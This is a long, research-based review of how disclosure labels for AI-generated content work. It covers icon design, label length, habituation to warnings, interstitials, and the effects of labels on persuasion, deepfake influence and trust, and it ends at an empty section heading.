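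It is good if a label makes viewers avoid a scam, but not if it makes them avoid a genuine video. In the earlier example, a detector flags 98 uploads, 18 of them genuine. Labelling them all "AI-generated" would be false for those 18. "Suspected AI" would be accurate, but might drive viewers away from those 18 creators. A platform can reduce the problem by using firm wording only when a mark in the file or the creator's declaration confirms AI use, and by asking the uploader about the rest before it publishes a label. If it does label uncertain cases, it can show its evidence, as X is testing, so that viewers can judge for themselves.

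### Icons with and without words

An icon takes up less space than words and needs no translation, but it informs only people who know what it means. Many apps put a sparkle, a small group of four-pointed stars, on buttons that start an AI feature, so a viewer who sees one on a photograph could take it for an offer to edit the picture. Even people who recognise the "Cr" badge have to open it to learn whether anyone used AI.

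The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary set of rules for AI companies and for people who publish AI content, includes a new icon in three variants. Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a page from an Italian compliance publisher, reproduces the Commission's instructions for using them:

- **Basic icon:** for use with the publisher's own text or with a clickable layer of further information. The Commission's example is a deepfake video with the words "voices generated with" followed by the icon.
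- **Fully AI-generated:** for content with no human-made elements apart from the prompt, such as an invented event.
- **Partially AI-modified:** for human-made content that someone has changed with AI, such as an authentic photograph with a politician's face swapped in.

The Commission tested the icons on users before releasing them in June 2026. It reports that the basic icon did better on every measure when it came with a text label such as "modified". Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the tests took place in several member states and that the versions with text were significantly clearer and more noticeable. Neither account gives the number of participants, the countries or the size of the improvement.

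The tests also had to fit a tight schedule. In March, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) presented "rough first iterations" of the icons in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* and wrote that they would "preferably test" them before the final version, which appeared on 10 June.

The result is believable because a symbol without words also did worst in MediaScience's study of video advertisements and in the older television study of product placement.

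However, adding text to an icon also makes the mark bigger, which may account for some of the gain in noticeability. Comparing an icon with and without text also does not show whether the icon adds anything to the text. The television study offers some evidence that it does, since a logo with text was the most effective notice tested. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026), written for web designers, recommends pairing any icon with plain text such as "AI-generated". The evidence supports this advice, and the text takes up very little space.

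The colours of the EU icons could undo some of this benefit. Publishers can download them in black or white, either solid or half-transparent. Half-transparent black on a white background has a contrast ratio of about 4 to 1, just below the accessibility minimum, and darker backgrounds reduce it further. Half-transparent white meets that minimum only on backgrounds close to black. Publishers who want people to read the word beside the icon should choose a solid version and put a plain box behind it.

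The Commission also advises publishers to use plain language, avoid abbreviations other than "AI", and attach a hidden description for screen readers. Labels for German or French readers probably need "KI" or "IA" instead, because those are the abbreviations they know.

### Short and long notices in eye-tracking studies

Two eye-tracking studies from 2026 seem to support opposite advice to designers about label length. Chen and colleagues studied 60 pupils in Henan and concluded that a simple label draws more attention than a detailed one. Prajod and colleagues concluded that one-line notices make news readers work harder and that detailed ones do not.

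In Henan, the researchers divided the pupils into three groups, and each pupil viewed six social media news posts with AI-generated images. One group saw no label, and another saw "Image is AI-generated" at the bottom of each post. The third saw a longer text in the same place, explaining that the AI had learned from a large number of images and asking readers to "carefully discern". The pupils looked at the short label for longer than the long one, relative to the labels' size.

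The adjustment for size matters because, in English translation, the short label has three words and the long one has 16. If a pupil looks at the short label for 0.9 seconds and the long one for 3 seconds, the short label still scores higher, at 0.30 seconds per word against 0.19. The finding therefore does not mean that the long label got less attention in total. It would also fit pupils who started reading the long label and gave up.

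The pattern reversed for the six posts each pupil saw with replies from a chatbot. Both labelled groups saw the words "AI social bots" after the account name. One group could also hover over the label to open a box explaining that a large language model produced the replies, and this group looked at the label for longer. The label was the same size for both groups, so adjusting for area could not have caused the difference. But the pupils had to point at the label to open the box, and people usually look where they point.

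Prajod and colleagues recruited 40 people on a research campus to read twelve short news articles that AI had edited or partly written. The first four articles had no notice. Above each of the other eight, half of the participants saw a one-line notice and half saw a notice of about 60 words that covered what the AI had done, the human review, and how to report errors. The researchers told participants to read the notice before the article, but three of the 20 people in each group (15%) said afterwards that they had not noticed or not read it in at least one session. The share is likely to be much higher in ordinary browsing, where nobody tells people to read the notice.

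The researchers removed these six people, and eye-tracking data were missing for four others, which left 30. They measured gaze over the notice and the article together, so they could not tell how long anyone looked at the notice itself. The Henan study also reports how long students looked at each whole post.

| Average time looking at the whole item, in seconds | No notice | Short notice | Long notice |
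|---|---|---|---|
| News post with an AI image (Chen and colleagues) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Chatbot reply (Chen and colleagues) | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| News article (Prajod and colleagues) | 53.5 | 58.7 | 49.5 |

In both studies, people looked longest at news items with a short notice and least at those with a long one, but the teams drew different conclusions. Chen and colleagues took longer looking as a sign of interest and checking. Prajod and colleagues took it as a sign of effort, arguing that a brief notice alerts readers to AI without explaining what the AI did, so readers search the article for clues.

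Some of Prajod and colleagues' data support the idea that vague wording caused the extra looking. The one-line notice on the edited articles said only that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process". Readers who saw it took about 13 seconds longer than those who saw the detailed notice. On the partly generated articles, the one-line notice clearly stated that AI had largely generated the text, and the gap was about 6 seconds. In interviews, several participants said the one-line notices left the AI's role unclear, and one doubted that their mother would understand the notice about editing.

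Participants may also have spent little time on detailed notices because they skipped them. They read the articles without notices at about five words a second, and at that pace a 60-word notice takes about 12 seconds. Yet people who saw the detailed notice spent four seconds less on the notice and article together than people spent on an article with no notice. If they read the whole notice, they must have rushed through the article in about 37 seconds instead of 53. It seems more likely that many skimmed the notice. Six participants predicted that people would skip notices of this length, as they do cookie banners. Participants may also have sped up with practice, since the articles without notices always came first, but that would apply to both groups.

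Each group had about 15 people, so a few slow readers could also have produced much of the gap between short and long notices. Neither kind of notice differed clearly from no notice, except that the one-line notice made people take longer to read lifestyle articles.

In the Henan questionnaires, the same kind of label had different effects on different content. The simple label raised pupils' trust in a chatbot account and their willingness to interact with it, but lowered their trust in the news posts. The long label on the news images reduced their stated willingness to share them. Because that label contained both an explanation and a caution, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Pupils who spent little time online responded best to the simple label, and heavy users to the explanation. This difference is based on only 54 usable questionnaires across three groups, which is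 too few to justify separate labels for new and experienced users.

### Detail for people who ask for it

Many people say they want labels to give more information. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one in Henan, showed 105 university students AI-generated images with three levels of label. The basic label had only the words "AI-generated". The middle one added a description of the image and the name of the AI model. The fullest one also had a disclaimer that the image might not accurately represent real events.

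Students rated the most detailed label more than a point higher than the basic one for informativeness on a five-point scale, and about 0.7 points higher for clarity. The amount of detail did not change how believable they found the images or how likely they said they were to like or share them. The researchers conclude that platforms can add detail without losing engagement. But the students had to rate each label, which gave them a reason to read all of it that people scrolling through a feed don't have.

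A layered design, with a short label that opens a longer explanation, could satisfy people who want detail without burdening everyone else. In Prajod and colleagues' analysis of 34 newsreaders, 22 preferred detailed notices, but 15 suggested a short notice with the option to open more. AlgoSoc proposes a quality label that would link to information on how a publisher used AI and what safeguards it applied. The experts who drafted the EU code also favour a second layer, citing "promising effects on trustworthiness", and have proposed a task force to add one to the common icon.

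People who want the option of more detail may never use it. The best available figure is Meta's count of about six actions for every 100,000 displays of its "AI info" label. At that rate, a label displayed a million times would lead about 60 people to the explanation. The rate may be higher for a suspicious video, because many of Meta's labels were on photographs that people had only retouched, and few viewers would want to know more about those. Even at a hundred times the rate, only 0.6% of displays would lead anyone to the explanation.

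Public figures on how many people open provenance badges are hard to find, and experiments on the badges have mostly measured something else. According to Chen, Wang and colleagues, a 2023 study by K. J. Kevin Feng and others found that detailed provenance information lowered people's trust, particularly in potentially deceptive media. That is encouraging for people who read the information, but it does not show how many would open it while scrolling. The pupils in Henan who could hover over the chatbot label did look at the box that appeared, but the study does not report how many opened it. Phone users would have to tap the label instead of hovering.

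Few people are likely to open the second layer, so the first should include everything viewers need to avoid being misled. Similarly, according to Freshfields, the final EU code requires a label that people can recognise immediately without any interaction. The second layer can hold the name of the tool, the editing history and a contact for reporting errors, which matter mostly to journalists, fact-checkers and unusually curious viewers.

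The first layer also has room for a short description of what the AI did. If someone adds a cloned voice to real footage, "AI-generated" may lead viewers to dismiss the footage as well. "Voice made with AI" takes about a second to read and identifies the part they should doubt. About a quarter of the students in Chen and Wang's study wanted to know whether AI had made all of an image or only part of it, and Prajod and colleagues' readers also complained about vague notices. The Commission's example, which puts "voices generated with" before the icon, takes the same approach.

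A platform can be this specific only if it knows what the AI did. Creators can provide that information by choosing "voice", "face" or "background" from a short menu when they upload. Automatic labels depend on the record in the file. If that record contains only a general note that someone modified the content with AI, the platform has to use a general label.

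## Interrupting the viewer, and what repetition does to attention

If few people look at a label and hardly any open its second layer, a designer can interrupt the viewer instead. Security researchers call a warning passive if it appears beside the content and lets people carry on, and active if it interrupts them. Most AI disclosure labels are passive. The usual active warning is an interstitial, a screen that covers the content until the viewer does something, such as pressing "Continue".

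A passive label takes about half a second to read, and viewers can ignore it. An interstitial takes time from everyone, including people who do not care how a video was made. Suppose a person scrolls past 200 posts a day, 60 of them made with AI. At two seconds each, interstitials on those 60 posts would take two minutes and 60 taps. If only one of the posts could mislead the person about anything important, the other 59 interruptions would be wasted.

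### Active and passive warnings in browsers

Web browsers have used both kinds of warning against phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. *You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) compared the two by testing 60 people who believed they were in a study of online shopping. Participants bought cheap items such as paper clips from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards, then checked their email. The researchers had sent them fake Amazon and eBay messages with links to imitation login pages that set off the browser's warning.

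| Warning | Participants | Entered their details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The passive warning did no better than having no warning, but its design was unusually weak. The small box could take up to five seconds to appear, and if the person was typing by then, the keystrokes closed it. Six of the ten people missed at least one warning this way. The result is a poor guide to how a well-placed passive label would do.

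Both active warnings blocked the page, but Firefox's protected everyone and Internet Explorer's protected about half. Internet Explorer used a similar screen for a less serious problem, out-of-date security certificates. Half of the Internet Explorer users said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of Firefox users, and people who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it. One commented, "Oh, I always ignore those". Firefox's warning was also easier to understand. Participants used the browser they already had, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

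### Twenty-five million real warnings

People may behave differently in a laboratory, where they feel safe and want to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, avoided this problem by using browser statistics that people had agreed to share. They recorded more than 25 million interstitial warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the site.

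| Click-through rate | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (the browser cannot verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at five of the six warnings, but not at Chrome's certificate warning. Certificate warnings are often false alarms, because a badly configured server can trigger them, but that was true in both browsers.

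Part of the gap in click-through rates for certificate warnings came from how the browsers worked. Firefox remembered approved sites and did not warn again, while Chrome warned on every visit. Someone who visited one site nine times despite its certificate problem and turned back once from another would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, so the warnings people could dismiss were more often on minor sites. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

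Requiring more clicks probably deterred fewer people than one might expect. Dismissing the certificate warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome, but about 85% of people who reached Firefox's final step completed it. People dismissed Chrome's malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks and Firefox's took one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide when they see the warning, and that further clicks rarely change their minds.

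The content of the warning screen seemed to matter. Chrome stated the specific problem in its main text, and its click-through rate ranged from 57% for expired certificates to 82% for certificates from an unrecognised issuer. Firefox put the reason in a later dialog box, where it made little difference to what people did. Google later tested a redesigned Chrome warning with visual cues that steered people towards the safe choice. In a field experiment, it raised the share of people who turned back by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released the design in Chrome 37, the share who turned back in everyday use rose from 37% to 62%. Because the new design changed so many people's behaviour, carelessness cannot fully explain why users click through warnings.

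An interstitial guarantees that people see a message, but not that they read it. Among Chrome users who dismissed the certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, enough time to read about six words. Users dismissed the most common type of certificate error fastest, which Akhawe and Felt interpret as a sign of fatigue. People clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of displays. That is far above the rate at which people tap Meta's AI label, but still too low to rely on for essential information.

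### Interrupting people on the way to false news

Security warnings protect people from personal harm, such as a stolen password, whereas a misleading article or picture seldom harms its reader directly. Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, tested whether the browser designs would also work against disinformation. Forty students looked up facts on Google, with two possible sources for each. In two of the four searches, the researchers attached a warning to one source. Half of the students saw a contextual warning, a line of text and a red icon beside the search result. The other half saw an interstitial after clicking the result.

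| | Contextual warning | Interstitial |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed it at all | 16 of 20 people | 20 of 20 people |
| Understood that it was about disinformation | 7 of 20 people | 12 of 20 people |
| Continued to the flagged site | 33 of 40 searches | 18 of 40 searches |
| Visited the other source | 11 of 40 searches | 23 of 40 searches |

Nine of the 16 people who noticed the contextual warning saw the icon but not the text, so the icon attracted their attention without informing them. Seven people thought the interstitial was about a virus or another security threat and quickly went back without reading it. The designers wanted people to go back, but these seven did so because they misunderstood the warning.

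Kaiser and colleagues showed eight interstitial warning designs to 238 online workers. People visited a second source in 86% of searches with a warning and 19% of those without one. The wording had no detectable effect on how often they did so. A screen that said only "WARNING: This website is dangerous" left people badly informed about the risk, yet it changed their behaviour about as much as the most informative design. The researchers suspect that friction, the extra effort of getting past the screen, was the main cause, though they did not test this directly.

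Turning back was also very easy, because at least two of the other seven search results contained the answer and none of the seven had a warning. Someone who meets an interstitial on a video in a feed can likewise swipe past it to the next video. An interstitial on every AI-made post would therefore probably reduce viewing of harmless animations as well as fakes, and a platform that counted only the drop in views could mistake annoyance for understanding. Interrupting every post is thus a poor way to inform people. The case for interrupting is strongest for a realistic fake of a serious event, where getting viewers to skip the content is useful even if they do not read the explanation.

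Some students in the first experiment objected to the interruption. Seven said disinformation was not a serious threat or was less harmful than malware, and seven distrusted warnings because of earlier false alarms. One said they would "probably turn it off in the settings" if the warning appeared often.

### How attention wears off

Habituation is different from tiredness. A tired person responds less to everything, whereas a habituated person responds less to one familiar thing and still reacts to something new. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain the process with a theory from psychology:

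1. When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a mental model of it.
2. When a similar warning appears, the brain compares it with the model automatically, without the person being aware of it.
3. If the two match, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the warning itself.
4. Each repetition makes the model more stable, so attention continues to fall.
5. A break lets the model fade, and attention partly recovers. A warning that looks different does not match the model, so it attracts attention again.

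The first repetitions reduce attention most. Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* quotes an earlier brain-imaging study by Anderson, Vance and colleagues, who found a "dramatic drop" in activity in the brain's visual processing areas after only the second exposure to a warning.

Vance and colleagues followed the process for longer. On five consecutive days, 15 participants lay in a brain scanner that also tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 40 security warnings mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Each warning appeared four times a day, for three seconds at a time. The average number of fixations per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to about 8.1 on the second and third, 7.7 on the fourth and 7.4 on the fifth. More than half of this 19% fall had happened by the second day.

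Attention also fell within each day and partly recovered overnight. Participants made about 0.25 fewer fixations with each repetition, or roughly 0.76 fewer on the fourth showing than on the first. By the next morning they had regained about 0.37, roughly half of the day's loss. Recovery seemed to weaken as the week went on, and the brain scans showed no significant recovery on the fifth day.

The experiment had few participants, who saw far more warnings than people normally do. They may also have looked at the warnings less because they recognised them faster.

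In a second experiment, Vance and colleagues measured what people did. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three of its apps on their own Android phones every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a screen listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. The analysis covered 102 people, who saw an average of 4.7 of these screens a day.

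Among those who always saw the same design, the share of risky apps rejected fell from 87% to 55%. In the statistical model, each additional screen reduced the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7%. This is barely noticeable for one screen, but the average participant saw about 71:

odds after 71 screens = 8.0 × 0.973⁷¹ ≈ 1.2

At odds of 8 to 1, people reject 89% of the risky apps, and at odds of 1.2 to 1, they reject about 54%. This calculation leaves out the recovery after breaks, which the model estimates separately, but it comes close to the observed fall.

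These were active warnings, since nobody could install an app without responding to one. An interstitial keeps people from missing a label, but it does not prevent habituation. Some of the decline may have had another cause. Participants installed risky apps and nothing bad happened, so they may have kept reading the warnings but decided they were unimportant.

### Warnings that change their appearance

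Vance and colleagues also tested polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance from one showing to the next. In the brain-scan experiment, half of the warnings appeared with a symbol, on a red background, jiggling or growing, in varying order. The number of fixations fell about a third more slowly with each repetition than it did for unchanging warnings. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs Over Time?* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), a separate account of the five-day study, reports that the advantage lasted all week.

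The app store had 16 variations and switched each participant to a new set of four every four days. People who saw them rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 76% at the end, a drop of 11 percentage points instead of 32. The changing designs slowed habituation considerably but did not stop it, and three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually get used to the changes themselves.

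An AI label has less room to vary because people have to recognise it as the same label each time. Designers of provenance badges and common icons rely on growing familiarity, which makes a label easier to understand but also easier to overlook. A reasonable compromise is to keep the words and symbol constant and vary the colour of the box or add a brief movement when the label appears. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI labels. Varying the wording would be riskier, because people might think that "AI-generated" and "Made with AI" meant different things.

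Changing only a label's wording does little to regain attention. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, in which only 14% of people immediately recognised that the contents of a familiar dialog box had changed. A platform that puts the same small grey tag on a retouched holiday photograph and a faked arrest, with only the wording changed, should expect most regular users to miss the difference. Egelman and colleagues recommend making serious warnings look different from minor ones, because Internet Explorer users had learned to ignore the phishing warning by dismissing a harmless one that looked similar.

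### When the label is on everything

Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, argues that labelling all AI-generated content would defeat the purpose, because constant labels become part of the interface and people stop responding even to the important ones. However, *Drowning in AI Slop* cites research in which social media users said they would prefer all AI-generated content to be labelled.

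The evidence on security warnings makes the prediction plausible. Someone who sees 20 AI labels a day would pass the app-store total of 71 in less than four days. Viewers also don't have to respond to AI labels, so they have less reason to keep reading them than participants had to check an app's permissions. But the percentages from the warning experiments don't apply directly to a small tag in a feed, where each label comes with a different picture and viewers may care much more about some pictures than others.

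No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to follow the same people's responses to AI labels beyond one session. Mitrevska and colleagues showed each participant 160 labelled faces in a single sitting, and mainly compared labelled faces with unlabelled ones, not the first labels with the last. Chen, Wang and colleagues collected all their students' ratings in one session. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, surveyed 877 Germans once, and *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) used focus groups and a single online survey. Someone who sees an AI label for the first time in a survey is probably more attentive than someone who has scrolled past thousands, so these studies may overstate how strongly people will respond after a year of seeing labels.

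*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) offers a hint of how repetition affects judgement, though it did not test labels. Participants' accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71% in their first ten answers to 61% in answers 21 to 30. Their accuracy at telling whether AI had written the text stayed at about 56%, but it started low and had little room to fall. The analysis is exploratory, and some participants dropped out, so the later answers came from a slightly different group.

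Until longer studies exist, the safest approach is to avoid unnecessary labels and interrupt viewers only in the few cases that justify it. Akhawe and Felt similarly advise designers to estimate how often a new warning will appear before they introduce it. Removing labels from trivial edits, as Meta partly did, reduces repetition, but viewers may then assume that AI played no part in anything without a label.

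### How to run the missing experiment

Researchers could get a first estimate of how attention to AI labels declines by comparing how many people look at the first and the thirtieth label in a single session with a simulated feed. One session may be enough for this because Vance, Kirwan and colleagues concluded that the decline they saw over a week resembled the decline within one sitting. Researchers would need several days or weeks to measure recovery, and real feeds to see how people behave outside a study room.

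Researchers could test AI labels without the platform's cooperation by using a browser plugin that participants install on their own computers. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes a plugin that randomly adds or omits misinformation labels as posts load, and records clicks, likes, shares and comments.

People will keep such a plugin for months. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a study of how ranking affects political polarisation, 17,095 people installed one between July and September 2024. Of these, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 5,294 still had it on 10 January. That would be enough people for a label experiment with several groups. But those who find labels irritating may be the first to remove the plugin, so researchers would have to compare dropout between the groups. The plugin also worked only in desktop browsers, and many people see most of their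 feeds on a phone.

The experiment should include people who start seeing labels late. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), a paper on software that advises decision-makers, separates the effect at a given time into two parts:

effect after repeated exposure = effect on someone new to it + effect of habituation

Suppose that after eight weeks, 25% of people who have had labels all along notice one, compared with 45% of people whose plugin hid the labels until that week. The measured drop from habituation is then 20 points. Comparing the first group only with its own first week could give a different answer, because the news, the feed and the share of AI content would also have changed. The true drop is probably larger than 20 points, because the second group would have seen AI labels before the study and on their phones.

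## What changes when people do notice the label

Noticing an AI label may not change how someone behaves. For example, a post might use an AI-generated photograph to claim that a bridge is unsafe. A viewer who reads the label learns that AI made the picture, but may still believe that the bridge is unsafe, want the council to close it, or share the post. Researchers measure all four outcomes (knowledge of the origin, belief in the claim, persuasion and engagement), and a label can change one without changing the others.

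*It Works When It Works* describes two online experiments that used political images and measured some of these outcomes separately. Participants who saw a label thought people had played a smaller part in making the image, whether or not AI had made it. They did not find the image less truthful, and they were no less willing to engage with it.

### Persuasion by a labelled message

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a label that people took in but that didn't change how much the message persuaded them. The study asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and rate their support again. Few people had firm views on the policies, which included salaries for college athletes and imports of medicines.

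AI wrote every message in the study, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an "expert AI model", told others that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no label. Among participants given the AI label, 94.6% believed that AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those given no label.

The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. The shift was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 points smaller to 1.96 points larger. Even at the low end, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. Participants' ratings of the message's accuracy and their willingness to share it did not differ significantly either.

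The team repeated the analysis without the 86 people who did not believe the label they saw. Removing people only from the labelled groups can bias a comparison, but 86 were too few to matter much here. The difference between the AI label and no label stayed close to zero.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the label is for. The result is discouraging for a legislator who hoped labels would blunt mass-produced AI propaganda. But according to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages using evidence and expert endorsement, and the researchers corrected the factual errors by hand. Knowing that AI wrote a sound argument gives a reader no obvious reason to reject it.

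The experiment also cannot show whether a plain "AI-generated" label would have weakened the messages, because the label it used, "Expert AI model", presented the author as an expert as well as disclosing that it was AI. Instagram's "AI info" label makes no claim of expertise. Gallegos and colleagues also expect labels to weaken AI messages more if the messages imitate personal human appeals instead of citing facts.

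### Deepfakes that viewers know to be fake

Who wrote a sound argument may not matter, but a faked confession is worthless as evidence once the viewer knows it is fake. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three preregistered experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, to test whether people disregard such a confession.

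In the first two experiments, a fictional local official appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake", with an explanation of the term. Others read only that deepfakes exist, or saw no warning. Some people saw a real version of each video, with an actor, and some saw a version of the bar scene in which noise covered the incriminating words. The table gives the share who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

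| What participants saw | Bribery, first experiment | Bribery, second experiment | Eating meat, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | Not tested | 86% | 88% |
| Deepfake, warning that deepfakes exist | Not tested | 63% | Not tested |
| Deepfake, warning about this video | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Real video, no warning | Not tested | 90% | 83% |
| Real video, false warning that it was a deepfake | Not tested | 66% | 79% |
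| Video with the confession covered by noise | 12% | 10% | Not tested |

In the second experiment, the deepfake raised the share of participants who relied on it from 10% to 86%, and the specific warning reversed about half of that increase. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, so the true fraction could be well above or below half.

Some viewers did not accept the warning. Across the three experiments, 110 of the 159 people who received the specific warning and saw the deepfake (69%) said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. In explaining why, more of them mentioned something in the video, such as a visual defect, than the warning.

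Disbelief does not explain the rest, however. Of the 129 people who had received a warning and thought the video was fake, 64 still used its content to conclude that the person was guilty. People who recognise a fake are probably more sceptical than average, so one would expect them to rely on it less than others would.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another explanation. The official and the influencer were invented, and participants had almost no other information about them. Some may have treated the video as a clue to the plot of a story and answered accordingly. Participants could choose "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone without evidence, but people who thought they were being asked about a story may not have chosen it. Viewers would have other knowledge about a real politician.

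Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave participants more background in a larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. They ran two experiments with 1,250 British adults in each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning lowered belief in the politician's guilt, but belief stayed higher than among people who had only read about the accident. In the second experiment, some people also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. Even when people received both this information and the warning, the video kept about half its effect.

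Spearing and colleagues suggest that people want a complete account of an event. If they discard the accusation, they no longer know who was driving, so they keep using it because they have no other explanation. On this theory, a label would work better with the true explanation attached, but a platform can seldom supply one automatically.

These warnings were much stronger than an ordinary AI label. In the follow-up, the warning filled the screen for at least five seconds and stated that the content was probably false. A small "AI-generated" tag doesn't include that statement, and viewers may see it only after the video has made an impression, so it would probably reduce a deepfake's influence less.

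### Distrust of true claims

A label that reduces belief does not necessarily make people better at telling true from false. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested this with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In their first experiment, each participant saw 16 headlines laid out as Facebook posts. Half were true and half were false, and half of each group appeared in a version written by ChatGPT. Participants rated either how accurate the headlines were or how likely they were to share them.

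Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while labelling it as false lowered them by 9.33. The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines, and on human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled. The evidence for an effect on perceived accuracy was stronger than for an effect on sharing, which was not statistically significant when the researchers analysed it separately.

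The AI label lowered headlines' accuracy ratings by 0.21 points on a six-point scale, but not because the headlines were worse. Without labels, participants had rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals, by 0.23 points, so the label roughly cancelled that advantage.

Their second experiment explains part of the distrust. Some participants read a definition of "AI-generated" before seeing the headlines. The label had no detectable effect when the definition said that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved the style, or that AI had drafted the article from a journalist's sources. When the definition said that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the label lowered ratings about as much as it did without a definition. People evidently assume that AI did the whole job unless told otherwise. This is another reason for labels to specify what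 AI did, when the platform knows.

An experiment published in 2026 had a more troubling result. The researchers used GPT-4 to write eight Chinese science posts in the style of the social network Weibo, four accurate and four based on known rumours, on topics such as cancer risks in food and the prevention of eye disease. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice at the top saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The 433 participants rated each post's credibility on a five-point scale.

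| | Effect of the label on credibility (five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Accurate posts | Down 0.21 |
| False posts | Up 0.71 |

Without labels, participants rated the accurate posts about 0.84 points above the false ones. With labels, this gap disappeared, and participants rated the false posts a trivial 0.09 points higher.

The researchers suggest that people see AI as objective but cold, which helps a false claim that looks like a hard fact and harms an explanation that needs human judgement. They also point to favourable attitudes to AI in China, but they tested neither idea. The word "detected" may also have led some readers to think someone had checked the post, in which case another wording might have had a different effect.

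Designing around this result would be unwise until someone repeats it. It rests on four false posts, which the researchers chose because pretest participants found them fairly unconvincing, and it conflicts with Altay and Gilardi's finding that false headlines lose credibility with a label. But in both experiments, labeled accurate content lost credibility. Platforms that label harmless and useful material should expect some readers to trust it less.

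### AI pictures in the news

In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, a University of Warwick working paper, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults a real choice, whereas Altay and Gilardi had asked people what they would do. Everyone read the same article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics, and could then ask for the site's weekly newsletter. The article had either the original agency photograph or a close AI-generated copy, each with or without a credit line. The AI image's credit line identified it as AI-generated and named the tool, OpenAI's DALL·E.

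| Picture | Said afterwards that it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI picture, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI picture, AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Neither the AI picture nor the label made a significant difference to requests for the newsletter. At first sight this resembles the result of the persuasion experiment, but here few people had absorbed the label. Almost half thought that the real photograph was fake, and barely more than half identified the AI picture even when a line beneath it said so. With the correction for guessing used earlier, the label informed only about 11% of those who would not otherwise have said that AI made the picture:

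(0.516 − 0.458) / (1 − 0.458) ≈ 0.11

Participants spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so haste was not the reason people missed the label. They were reading an article, and readers routinely skip the credit line under a picture.

People's beliefs about the picture did go along with their choices. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter than those who thought it was real, and they rated the site's quality lower. This was true whichever picture they had seen. If that gap is a real effect of the belief, a label that changes the beliefs of 5.8% of readers would lower requests by only about 0.6 points:

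0.058 × 10 ≈ 0.6

The experiment could not have detected a change that small, so its null result does not rule out that the site would lose readers if more of them noticed the label.

The 10-point gap is weaker evidence than the average results, because the researchers did not assign beliefs at random. Someone who already distrusts the news may both suspect the picture and refuse the newsletter. Participants also answered the question about the picture after deciding on the newsletter, and may have used their answer to justify that decision. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of belief by using only the differences in belief caused by the randomly assigned labels. That analysis supported a drop in the site's perceived quality, but its estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to show whether belief affected them.

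### Likes, shares and sales

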